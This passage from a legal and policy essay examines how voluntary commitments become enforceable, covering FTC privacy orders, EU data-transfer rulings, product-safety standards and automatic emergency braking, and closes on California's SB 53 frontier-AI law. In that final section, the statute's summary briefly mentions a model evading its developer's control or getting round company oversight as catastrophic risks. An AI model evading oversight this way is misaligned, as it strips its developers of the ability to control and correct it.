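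The FTC and the company, now called Meta, still disagree about who controls the order. In 2023 the agency proposed tightening it, partly by banning Meta from using minors' data to target advertising. Kelly ruled that he had no jurisdiction to intervene, but an appeals court reversed him in May 2025 (MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The government maintains that Meta settled knowing that the FTC could modify its own order (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). Meta's lawyer has since argued that only the court has jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). If the government is right, a consent order can work like a regulation for a single company, because the FTC can add duties after the company has signed. That would make the orders more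 useful to the FTC, but companies might become less willing to accept them.

### Why so few courts tested the FTC's approach

No judge decided in any of these cases whether the company had deceived anyone. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and most companies settle at that point. A first settlement usually involves no fine and no admission of guilt, while a company that fights must pay its lawyers and endure more bad publicity.

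The procedure also favours the agency. The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge, and the commissioners who approved the complaint then hear any appeal. The company can go to an independent court only after that. The medical laboratory LabMD persuaded the administrative judge to dismiss the complaint against it, but the commissioners overruled him. LabMD won in a federal appeals court five years after the complaint, but it had already gone out of business.

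Judges reviewing a settlement usually ask only whether it is acceptable, and Kelly's deference in the Facebook case is typical. One exception came in September 2026, when a federal judge rejected a $400 million settlement between the Justice Department and TikTok over children's data, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). The deal would also have cancelled an earlier FTC settlement with TikTok. The case concerned the children's privacy statute, not a broken promise.

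The small number of court decisions is a problem for Solove and Hartzog's claim that the FTC's settlements amount to a new common law. Judges who develop common law hear both sides and explain why one wins. In the settlements, the FTC wrote the complaint and negotiated the order, and nobody argued the other side in public. Two appeals courts eventually heard from companies that had refused to settle.

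### Wyndham: authority over data security

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole customers' payment details, which led to more than $10 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued Wyndham for deception, because its privacy policy had overstated its security, and separately for unfairness. Only the unfairness claim reached the appeals court at this stage (Akin Gump's *3rd Circuit Affirms FTC’s Cybersecurity Oversight*). Ambro (2015) noted in the Third Circuit's opinion that the FTC had been bringing data security cases since 2005.

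FindLaw's *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015) reports that the court ruled for the FTC on both main questions. Careless data security could be an unfair practice, and Wyndham had fair notice that its own practices might break the law. Wyndham had argued, as Domino's did in the later accessibility case, that no regulation specified what it had to do. The judges replied that a company only needed to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair under the statute. The unfairness test weighs the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security, and Wyndham could make that comparison because hackers had already breached its systems twice.

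Soft law helped the FTC on this point. In 2007 the agency had published a nonbinding guide to data security for businesses, which advised against many of the practices it later accused Wyndham of. The court did not treat the guide as law, but thought it could have helped Wyndham see the danger. But the judges rejected the FTC's argument that its settlements with other companies had created standards for judging Wyndham, as an analysis on JD Supra pointed out. This weakens the comparison between FTC settlements and common law, in which an earlier decision can bind people who had no part in it.

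A broken promise can help prove unfairness as well as deception. Wyndham's privacy policy mattered to the unfairness claim even though the deception claim was not before the court. An injury counts as unfair only if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and customers who read a misleading policy had no reason to book elsewhere. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, the judges called it inequitable for a company to attract privacy-conscious customers with a published policy, break it at their expense and keep the profits.

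The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and Wyndham settled in December 2015 without paying a penalty. It agreed to yearly audits against the payment card industry's security standard or a comparable one. The card companies had written that standard and already required it by contract, but the settlement also made it part of a federal court order binding Wyndham.

### LabMD: an order too vague to enforce

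LabMD tested patients for cancer and kept their records. Its billing manager had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, and had accidentally shared a folder on her computer with other LimeWire users. The folder contained a 1,718-page file with personal information on 9,300 people. In 2008 the data security company Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

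The FTC decided that LabMD's data security was unreasonable as a whole and therefore unfair. It ordered the company to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit vacated the order in June 2018. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat wrote that the order required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without prohibiting any particular act.

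Tjoflat illustrated the problem by imagining the FTC trying to enforce such an order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD has failed to adopt a security measure, x. The FTC's expert testifies that every reasonable programme includes x, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagrees. The order does not mention x, so the judge cannot tell who is right. If he requires x anyway, he has rewritten the order, and the FTC may soon return to ask for y. In practice the judge would be helping to run the company. A narrow order, such as one requiring LabMD to stop employees installing unauthorised programs, would have avoided this.

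The court assumed without deciding that LabMD's poor security was unfair, so it did not contradict Wyndham. A court can use a general standard such as reasonableness to judge a company's past conduct, but an order must be more precise before a court can punish a company for disobeying it. The ruling still had wide consequences because, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), most of the FTC's existing data security orders contained similar language. Lilly's order had used it as early as 2002.

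The decision gives enforcers a reason to use detailed soft standards, because a technical standard that lists particular measures supplies the specifics that LabMD's order lacked. The FTC has also made its own orders more specific. In 2019, for example, it required Facebook to encrypt users' passwords and scan for any stored unprotected. Orders that only forbid false statements are less vulnerable to Tjoflat's objection, because a judge can compare what the company said with what it did.

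### Money for a first offence

For decades the FTC could still make a first offender pay by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section mentions only injunctions, but the FTC would ask the judge to order the company to refund its customers or give up its profits. Courts generally allowed this until 2019, when one appeals court reversed its earlier position (Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*). In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in a case about deceptive payday loans, reversing an award of $1.27 billion (Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021)).

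The FTC can still recover money, but more slowly. It must first obtain an order in its own administrative proceedings (Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021)), and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Many broken promises would not meet that standard. An employee's careless email, such as the one at Lilly, is deceptive under the FTC's approach but hardly fraudulent. So a company that breaks a promise for the first time can often expect an order about its future conduct without having to pay anything.

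State attorneys general can do more, because many state consumer laws provide for civil penalties on a first violation. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and change its products to settle child safety claims by 47 state attorneys general and several other jurisdictions. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) reported concern that some of the changes would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. This usual complaint about regulation by litigation applies more strongly here than to the FTC's privacy orders, because Meta faced enormous losses.

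### Safe Harbor: a promise that courts found insufficient

European law used American companies' promises to decide whether they could receive personal data from Europe. A 1995 directive generally prohibited companies from sending personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately, and the United States had no general privacy law. In 2000 the European Commission and the US government agreed on the Safe Harbor principles. An American company could join by declaring each year that it followed them, and the Commission accepted that data sent to such a company was adequately protected.

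Companies did not have to join Safe Harbor, but falsely declaring that they complied with it was deceptive under US law. The system therefore depended on the FTC to enforce these voluntary declarations. The agency did not bring its first Safe Harbor case until 2009. In 2011, it charged Facebook with, among other things, falsely claiming to comply with Safe Harbor.

In 2013 the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much data American agencies collected from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook's European subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused, citing the Commission's decision on Safe Harbor. Schrems challenged the refusal, and in October 2015 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, declared the Commission's decision invalid.

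The court accepted that a system could rely on voluntary declarations if someone effectively detected and punished violations. Safe Harbor's main defect was that it bound only the companies. Its principles gave priority to US national security and law enforcement, so a company could follow them and still have to hand over its customers' data. European citizens also had no legal remedy against the American authorities. Thousands of companies lost the legal benefit of their promises, even if they had kept them.

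In 2016 the Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck this down too, in a second case that began with Schrems's complaint. The judges found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

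The EU's Court of Justice allowed companies to keep sending data outside the EU under standard contracts approved by the European Commission, provided that the receiving country's law did not prevent the recipient from honouring them. In 2023 the Irish regulator applied this condition to Meta, fining it €1.2 billion for continuing to send data to the United States under such contracts.

The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, also dates from 2023. Companies still join voluntarily, but a presidential order now limits surveillance, and a new Data Protection Review Court can give the intelligence agencies binding instructions. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's approval of the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent because it belongs to the executive branch, and that the agencies could still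 collect data in bulk without prior permission.

The General Court dismissed Latombe's case on 3 September 2025. It found sufficient safeguards for the review court's independence and held that it was enough to review bulk collection afterwards. But it considered only the law and facts of July 2023, when the Commission gave its approval, so it did not assess President Trump's dismissal in January 2025 of most members of a board that helps oversee the system. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The appeal matters even to companies that have kept every promise, because the safeguards he disputes rest on a presidential order that a later president can revoke.

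### IAB Europe: responsibility for writing the rules

Another European case concerned IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertisers, which launched its voluntary Transparency and Consent Framework in 2018 to help companies comply with EU data protection law. When a website visitor accepts or refuses tracking, the site's consent banner records the choices in a string of characters. Advertising companies read the string to find out what they may do with the visitor's data.

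The Belgian data protection authority decided in 2022 that the framework itself broke the law. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 as a "controller", the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. IAB Europe replied that it had only written a standard and never saw the data. The Brussels Market Court, which hears appeals against the authority, asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

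In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifiable person, for example through an internet address. It also found that IAB Europe appeared to share responsibility with its members for recording visitors' choices, even without access to the data. IAB Europe set rules for how members must create, store and share the string, and it could suspend members who broke them. The court added that this did not automatically make IAB Europe responsible for what advertisers later did with the data.

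The Market Court applied this guidance in May 2025. It annulled the Belgian authority's decision on procedural grounds, but reached the same conclusion that IAB Europe was jointly responsible for handling the string, and kept the fine. It rejected the authority's broader finding that IAB Europe was also responsible for the advertising auctions that followed.

IAB Europe was liable partly because it had made its framework effective. A body that only publishes voluntary advice, as the World Wide Web Consortium does with its accessibility guidelines, has much less control over what companies do. The ruling could therefore discourage industry groups from policing their own standards. It also gives regulators one defendant to pursue instead of hundreds of members.

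### What made the promises enforceable

The wording mattered most in the cases about particular uses of data, where GeoCities' promise not to release optional answers and Facebook's description of "Friends Only" could each be compared with the company's records. Lilly's case shows that a regulator can also enforce a general assurance, but the regulator then has to argue about what the assurance meant, and no court has confirmed the FTC's interpretation.

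The promises were also made to consumers, who handed over their information after being told what would happen to it. This makes materiality easy to establish and limits a company's freedom to change its policy later. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC argued that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair, and Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A company can usually drop a privacy promise for new customers, but not for data it already holds. Promises about future products are easier to drop, because customers have not yet handed over anything in return.

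Finally, the FTC was responsible for enforcing the promises. Few users could have discovered what Facebook's developers were collecting, and few would have found it worthwhile to sue. The FTC could investigate, supervise the company for twenty years and later obtain a much larger penalty. But enforcement is not guaranteed, as the FTC's slow start on Safe Harbor shows.

The evidence that enforcement made policies vaguer is suggestive but not strong. Solove and Hartzog's observation that lawyers began to avoid specific commitments fits the incentives, but it did not come from a systematic comparison. In a 2021 study of more than a million privacy policies from two decades, Amos and colleagues found that the policies had doubled in length, become harder to read, and often failed to mention common tracking technologies. But a long, difficult policy is not necessarily vague, and new disclosure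 laws also made policies longer. A California statute in force since 2004 requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, so these companies can no longer avoid being held to a policy by not publishing one.

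## Product safety: industry standards as the measure of reasonable care

A company writes its own privacy policy, so it has some control over what the FTC can hold it to. It has less control in a negligence case, where a jury may compare its conduct with industry practice or with a standard its competitors helped to write. An injured customer can use such a standard against a company that never promised to follow it, and a company that did follow the standard will cite its compliance as a defence.

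### The tugs without radios

The tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues cite is the leading American authority. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, left Virginia for New York, each towing three barges. They passed a safe anchorage in Delaware in fair weather, but a gale blew up the next day and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey with its coal. According to Petersen's case summary, *The T.J. Hooper*, four other tugs in the area had radios, received the storm warnings and sheltered in Delaware.

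In *The T. J. Hooper*, the trial judge blamed the tugs' owner for not providing working radio receivers, which he found nearly all tugs on that coast used. On that finding, the owner had simply fallen below its trade's usual practice. In the Second Circuit's 1932 decision, Judge Learned Hand disagreed about the practice, because only one tug company supplied radios and the others left the matter to their crews. He held the owner liable anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt useful equipment. Casebriefs, a website for law students, summarises the rule as weighing a precaution's usefulness against its cost.

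American courts still follow Hand's approach, and they generally treat written industry standards, like custom, as evidence that does not settle the case. So a company sued for negligence, as some AI developers now are, cannot end the case by proving it did what its competitors did. Doctors are the main exception, since many courts still judge them by the customary practice of their profession.

In most states, by contrast, a company that violates a mandatory safety standard is automatically negligent if the violation causes the kind of injury the standard aims to prevent. Complying is usually not a complete defence, because regulators often set only a minimum. Turning an industry standard into a regulation therefore greatly increases the legal risk for companies that miss it, while only slightly reducing the risk for those that meet it.

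Under strict liability, the jury may never hear about the industry standard. In December 2023, Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a verdict against Werner, a scaffold manufacturer. The trial judge had refused to let Werner show that its scaffold met industry and federal workplace standards, because the jury had to decide whether the scaffold was defective, not whether Werner had been careful. Many other states admit such evidence.

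### Courts and mandatory safety rules

A jury can act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator can require a precaution in advance. But the regulator's rule must survive judicial review. Two decisions from 1983 had opposite effects on safety rules.

The first concerned cars. The US government had required seatbelts in all new cars since the late 1960s, but too few people wore them. It therefore considered "passive restraints", airbags or automatic belts attached to the door, which protect people without any action on their part. In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended a planned requirement because he expected public resistance, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor dropped the trial and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by model year 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, estimated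 that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

In 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA rescinded the requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts before it took effect. The agency had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them that way, so NHTSA thought the requirement might cost $1 billion and achieve little. The insurer State Farm and an insurers' association sued.

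In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that NHTSA's decision to rescind was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags, which would have addressed its concern about detachable belts. All nine justices agreed on this. Five also thought NHTSA had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly.

The carmakers argued that the Court should treat the decision like a refusal to make a rule, which courts review much more leniently. The Court replied that an agency that revokes a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment and must justify the change. EPA will have to meet the same requirement when it defends its repeal of the endangerment finding.

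The Court did not reinstate the passive restraint rule, however, but told NHTSA to reconsider. The Transportation Department then adopted a new requirement, phased in over four years from September 1986, as the Justice Department explained in a later brief. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts, and the requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable seatbelt laws. Congress made airbags compulsory in a 1991 statute.

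The other 1983 decision removed a safety rule. Builders used to insulate houses by pumping foam into the walls, and the foam gave off formaldehyde gas. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household products, banned the foam in homes and schools in 1982, after residents had complained of breathing problems and irritation and a laboratory study had found nasal cancer in rats exposed to high levels of formaldehyde. The Commission used this study and measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam to estimate that living in such a home for nine years could cause up to 51 additional cancers per million people.

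In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation for lack of substantial evidence. Many of the measurements came from homes whose occupants had complained, so they could not represent the average home, and the Commission had never tested a random sample. The judges also doubted that one experiment on rats could support such a precise estimate of cancer risk. Eleven studies covering 10,000 workers had found no statistically significant increase in cancer, though the Commission objected that these studies were too small and did not account for how much formaldehyde the workers had inhaled.

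The government's top appellate lawyer decided not to appeal, although he assured the Commission that he did not disagree with the merits of its ban, according to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen, but this does not establish how dangerous it was at the low levels found in insulated homes. The court's criticism of the measurements was fair, but its ruling ended the ban after about a year, and the Commission had spent six years on it.

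### When a voluntary standard prevents regulation

In 1981 Congress made it harder for the Commission to regulate. Under the amended Consumer Product Safety Act, the Commission must rely on an industry's voluntary standard if following it would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply substantially. To issue its own rule, the Commission must find that at least one of these conditions is not met, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would work.

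The Supreme Court told EPA in 2007 that voluntary programmes did not justify avoiding a decision on greenhouse gases, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission's statute makes voluntary standards a reason not to issue mandatory ones. An industry can keep its standard voluntary by making it good enough and following it, so companies have an incentive to write one before the Commission does.

A dispute over window blinds tested how much protection this gives. Young children can strangle themselves in the cords, and the manufacturers' trade association has had a voluntary standard addressing this since 1996. The 2018 version eliminated most accessible cords from ready-made blinds but not from custom-made ones, which account for 44% of units sold. In November 2022 the Commission unanimously extended essentially the same restriction to custom blinds, and the association challenged the rule in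 court.

In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit agreed with the Commission that the voluntary standard was inadequate. The standard allowed a continuous loop of cord if the blind came with a device to hold the cord taut against the wall. Buyers could leave the device off, and several injuries had involved blinds with the device installed. The Commission was entitled to try to eliminate the danger, not just reduce it.

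The court nevertheless struck down the rule for three other reasons:

- **Undisclosed evidence.** The Commission based its estimate of the benefits on 209 deaths and near-deaths but did not publish the reports during the rulemaking. In 123 of these cases it did not know whether the blind was ready-made or custom.
- **Costs.** It calculated the cost from the prices of mainly ready-made blinds, although custom blinds are more expensive.
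- **Deadline.** It gave companies 180 days to comply because one manufacturer said this was enough. At least 401 commenters disagreed, and its own staff had recommended one or two years.

The judges also found arithmetic errors, including one that put 54.4% of 134,867 at zero. The Commission could correct all these mistakes in a new rulemaking. But this rule never took effect because the court had suspended it in January 2023, as Public Citizen's *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass’n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* recounts.

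The Commission had more success with the industry's own standard. It used a separate power to declare blinds that do not meet the 2018 version a "substantial product hazard", according to CPSC's *Window Coverings 15(j) Rule Business Guidance*. Companies must report such products to the Commission, which can order a recall. This made the voluntary standard compulsory in practice, probably at little cost to members of the Window Covering Manufacturers Association. The association wrote in *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* that the industry had always considered compliance mandatory. The stricter rule, which the court vacated, would have forced members to change their products.

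### From rules to recalls

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst found that NHTSA had largely turned from writing rules to recalling defective cars by the mid-1970s, and they blamed decisions like these for the change. Congress had created the programme in 1966 mainly to write rules that would force carmakers to develop safer designs.

When NHTSA issued a rule, judges examined its evidence and test methods closely. In 1972 an appeals court accepted the passive restraint requirement in principle but blocked it because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court suspended important parts of a truck brake standard. Recalls carried much less legal risk for NHTSA, because it mostly had to show that a significant number of parts had failed, and judges usually agreed with it.

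A recall can make a car as safe as its manufacturer intended, but it cannot add a precaution the manufacturer never planned. Mashaw and Harfst therefore thought the change had been bad for safety. They thought judges were only partly to blame. In 1974, for example, after angry drivers complained, Congress banned rules requiring a device that stopped a car from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

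Their account is persuasive about NHTSA, but other agencies may have reacted differently. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, examined federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 and found little evidence that legal procedures had seriously slowed it overall. *State Farm* also complicates the argument, since judicial review there stopped NHTSA from abandoning a rule. Strict review makes rules harder both to adopt and to repeal, so it helps whoever prefers the status quo. With a voluntary commitment, that is usually the company that made it.

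### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, or brakes harder if the driver brakes too lightly. Automakers first pledged voluntarily to make it standard, and about eight years later a federal regulation required it, so its history shows what each stage contributed.

In March 2016, twenty carmakers, which together sold about 99% of new cars in the United States, pledged to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars by September 2022. They made the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. NHTSA expected the pledge to make the system standard three years sooner than a regulation would.

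Consumer advocates had petitioned NHTSA for a regulation two months before the pledge, and the agency refused in January 2017. The Arizona Supreme Court set out the agency's reasons in *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022). NHTSA thought that the pledge, its own safety ratings and those of independent organisations would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. It also said that a rulemaking could delay making automatic braking standard by three years or more, that it had other priorities, and that it could still write a rule later if necessary. The pledge's first legal effect was therefore to help NHTSA justify not regulating, much as EPA had used voluntary programmes in 2003.

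The Arizona case arose from a 2015 crash in which a Jeep Grand Cherokee hit Melissa Varela's stationary car at high speed, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter, Vivian. The manufacturer, which the court called Chrysler, made automatic braking standard on two expensive versions of the 2014 model. It was optional on the version in the crash, and this Jeep did not have it. Varela sued Chrysler for negligence and for selling a defective product.

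Chrysler argued that federal law preempted the claim because NHTSA had deliberately left carmakers free to decide when to install automatic braking, and a state jury could not take that choice away. Its best precedent was *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the US Supreme Court blocked a claim over a Honda with no driver's airbag. The Court did so because the passive restraint rule that followed State Farm had deliberately given carmakers a choice of equipment for safety reasons.

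The Arizona court distinguished that case because NHTSA had issued no regulation on automatic braking. The agency had refused the petition because it thought a rule would be unnecessary and slow, not because it thought leaving manufacturers a choice would make cars safer. The court thought a 2002 Supreme Court case was more similar. In that case, a woman fell from a boat and died after hitting its propeller, and the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not stop a jury from deciding that the boat should have had one. NHTSA wanted automatic braking in more cars sooner, and a verdict for Varela would encourage that.

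Carmakers therefore got more protection from a regulation that gave them several options than from a voluntary pledge and the government's refusal to regulate. A company that worries about jury verdicts may have good reason to prefer a weak regulation to no regulation.

The ruling allowed Varela's claim to continue but did not decide whether a careful manufacturer would have fitted the system. The pledge would have been weak evidence on that question, since Chrysler made it after the crash and had until 2022 to keep it. The fact that Chrysler included automatic braking on other versions of the same car was better evidence that the precaution was feasible. Insurance Journal's *Arizona High Court Rules Jeep Can Be Sued Over Girl’s Death* (2022) quoted a complaint that carmakers bundled the safety feature with extras such as leather seats. Chrysler replied that its Jeep had met every federal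 safety standard and that automatic braking could not prevent all crashes.

Congress had already stopped NHTSA from relying on the pledge. The infrastructure law of November 2021 ordered the Transportation Department to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance technology, but let it choose when carmakers must comply. The rule the department issued in 2024 goes much further than the pledge.

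| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | At least 95% of each company's cars and lighter trucks | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph; brake at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Detect them in daylight and darkness; brake at up to 45 mph |
| Main deadline | September 2022, or 2025 for heavier trucks | September 2029 |
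| Penalty for falling short | None | Recalls and civil penalties |

In December 2023 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that all twenty carmakers had met their pledge for cars and lighter trucks. But a car could meet the pledge and still hit a pedestrian, or hit another car at motorway speed. NHTSA estimated that its rule would save at least 360 lives a year, even though most new cars already had some form of automatic braking.

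The industry objected to the new performance requirements. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) lists Toyota, Volkswagen and the main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, among those who asked the agency to reconsider the rule. The agency made minor changes in November 2024, and the Alliance sued in the D.C. Circuit on 17 January 2025 to have the rule repealed. Its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), still called the system "a game-changing safety technology" and mentioned the voluntary commitment.

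Three days later the Trump administration took office. In February 2025 the court granted the government's request to put the case on hold, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explained that model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light.

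Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the proposed delay unnecessary, partly because about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Despite the statement's title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline remains in force while NHTSA takes public comments. The 90% figure does not quite address NHTSA's concern that existing systems cannot yet pass the stricter tests. However, regulators often set such tests to make companies improve their technology, and the original rule gave carmakers more than five years to do it.

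The 2016 pledge itself never became enforceable. Today a company could sell a new car without automatic braking and risk only lost sales, poor safety ratings and a negligence suit like Varela's. The 2021 statute was the decisive step because it required NHTSA to write a rule whether or not the pledge was working. The 2024 rule required carmakers to install automatic braking, with a later deadline and a higher standard than the pledge's. NHTSA can delay or weaken the rule if it gives adequate reasons, but the statute prevents it from going back to the pledge alone.

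Courts contributed very little to this change. No court ordered NHTSA to act, and the Arizona Supreme Court ruled four months after Congress had passed the statute. This order of events supports Wildeford's account, in which voluntary practices spread through an industry until legislators can require them at modest cost. Automatic braking is a favourable example, though, because it already worked, customers wanted it, and insurers published tests showing which cars had it.

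### European standards and EU law

European product law gives private standards a more formal role. Since 1985 the European Union has usually limited its product legislation to essential requirements, such as the rule that a toy must not endanger children. The European Commission then asks private standards bodies to write the technical details. When the Commission publishes a reference to the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a harmonised standard. A product that meets the standard is legally presumed to meet the essential requirements the standard covers.

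Manufacturers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that don't must prove in another way that their products meet the requirements. This can be expensive, so many treat the standard as compulsory. The EU's code of practice for AI is weaker because, unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a presumption that companies following it meet the requirements.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether such a standard was law. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. Repairs cost the builder about €1.5 million, and it sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the harmonised standard for the stone, so the EU judges had to decide whether they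 could interpret a document written by a private body.

The Court of Justice held that they could, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested it, supervised the work and given it legal effect by publishing its reference. But the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract, and the presumption that the stone was fit for use did not mean that it was good enough under Irish sales law. The European position on liability is therefore close to the American one, since a private standard can have official status without deciding a dispute between two companies.

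The ruling had a larger effect on how officials handle standards. Because the Court could now examine them as law, the Commission began checking drafts more strictly, and industry groups complained about delays in publishing the references.

It also weakened the case for charging people to read them. Standards bodies claim copyright in their texts and sell copies to pay for their work. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires, and that a standard that creates a legal presumption is part of that law. It ordered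 access without deciding whether copyright protected the standards.

In the United States, the D.C. Circuit reached a similar result on different grounds. It ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online without charge once governments had incorporated them into law, because doing so was fair use, an exception to copyright. Neither ruling requires free access to a purely voluntary standard, although an American jury may still use such a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

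## Laws that bind AI companies to their own safety plans

Recent American laws on frontier AI list the subjects that a safety plan must cover but let each company decide what to promise on them, whereas a safety regulation sets the same requirements for every company in an industry. A public enforcer can penalise an AI company that breaks its own plan. The French statute behind the TotalEnergies case uses a similar method, but it also lets judges consider whether the plan is adequate. Enforcement under the American laws depends mostly on whether the company followed its plan.

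Laws that bind AI companies to their own safety plans avoid two problems with older approaches. Deception law protects consumers' choices, so it is awkward to apply to promises about how a company tests a model before anyone can buy it. A regulator could instead write detailed rules for testing, but that can take years, and the rules might be out of date by the time they take effect. The disadvantage of the newer laws is that the company writes the rule a court will hold it to.

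### California's SB 53

California was the first state to adopt this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature presented the law as a way to build on existing practice. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it observed that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

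The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

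The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm to a single user, however serious.

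Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has crossed them
- applying safeguards when it has
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
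- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the plan
- managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight

The law lists the subjects a safety plan must cover but lets the developer decide what the plan says about them. It does not specify where a threshold should lie, for example, and a developer that hardly uses outside assessors can comply by describing that approach. Once the developer publishes its plan, however, the law requires it to "comply with" that plan. The attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach even if it misled nobody and caused no harm.

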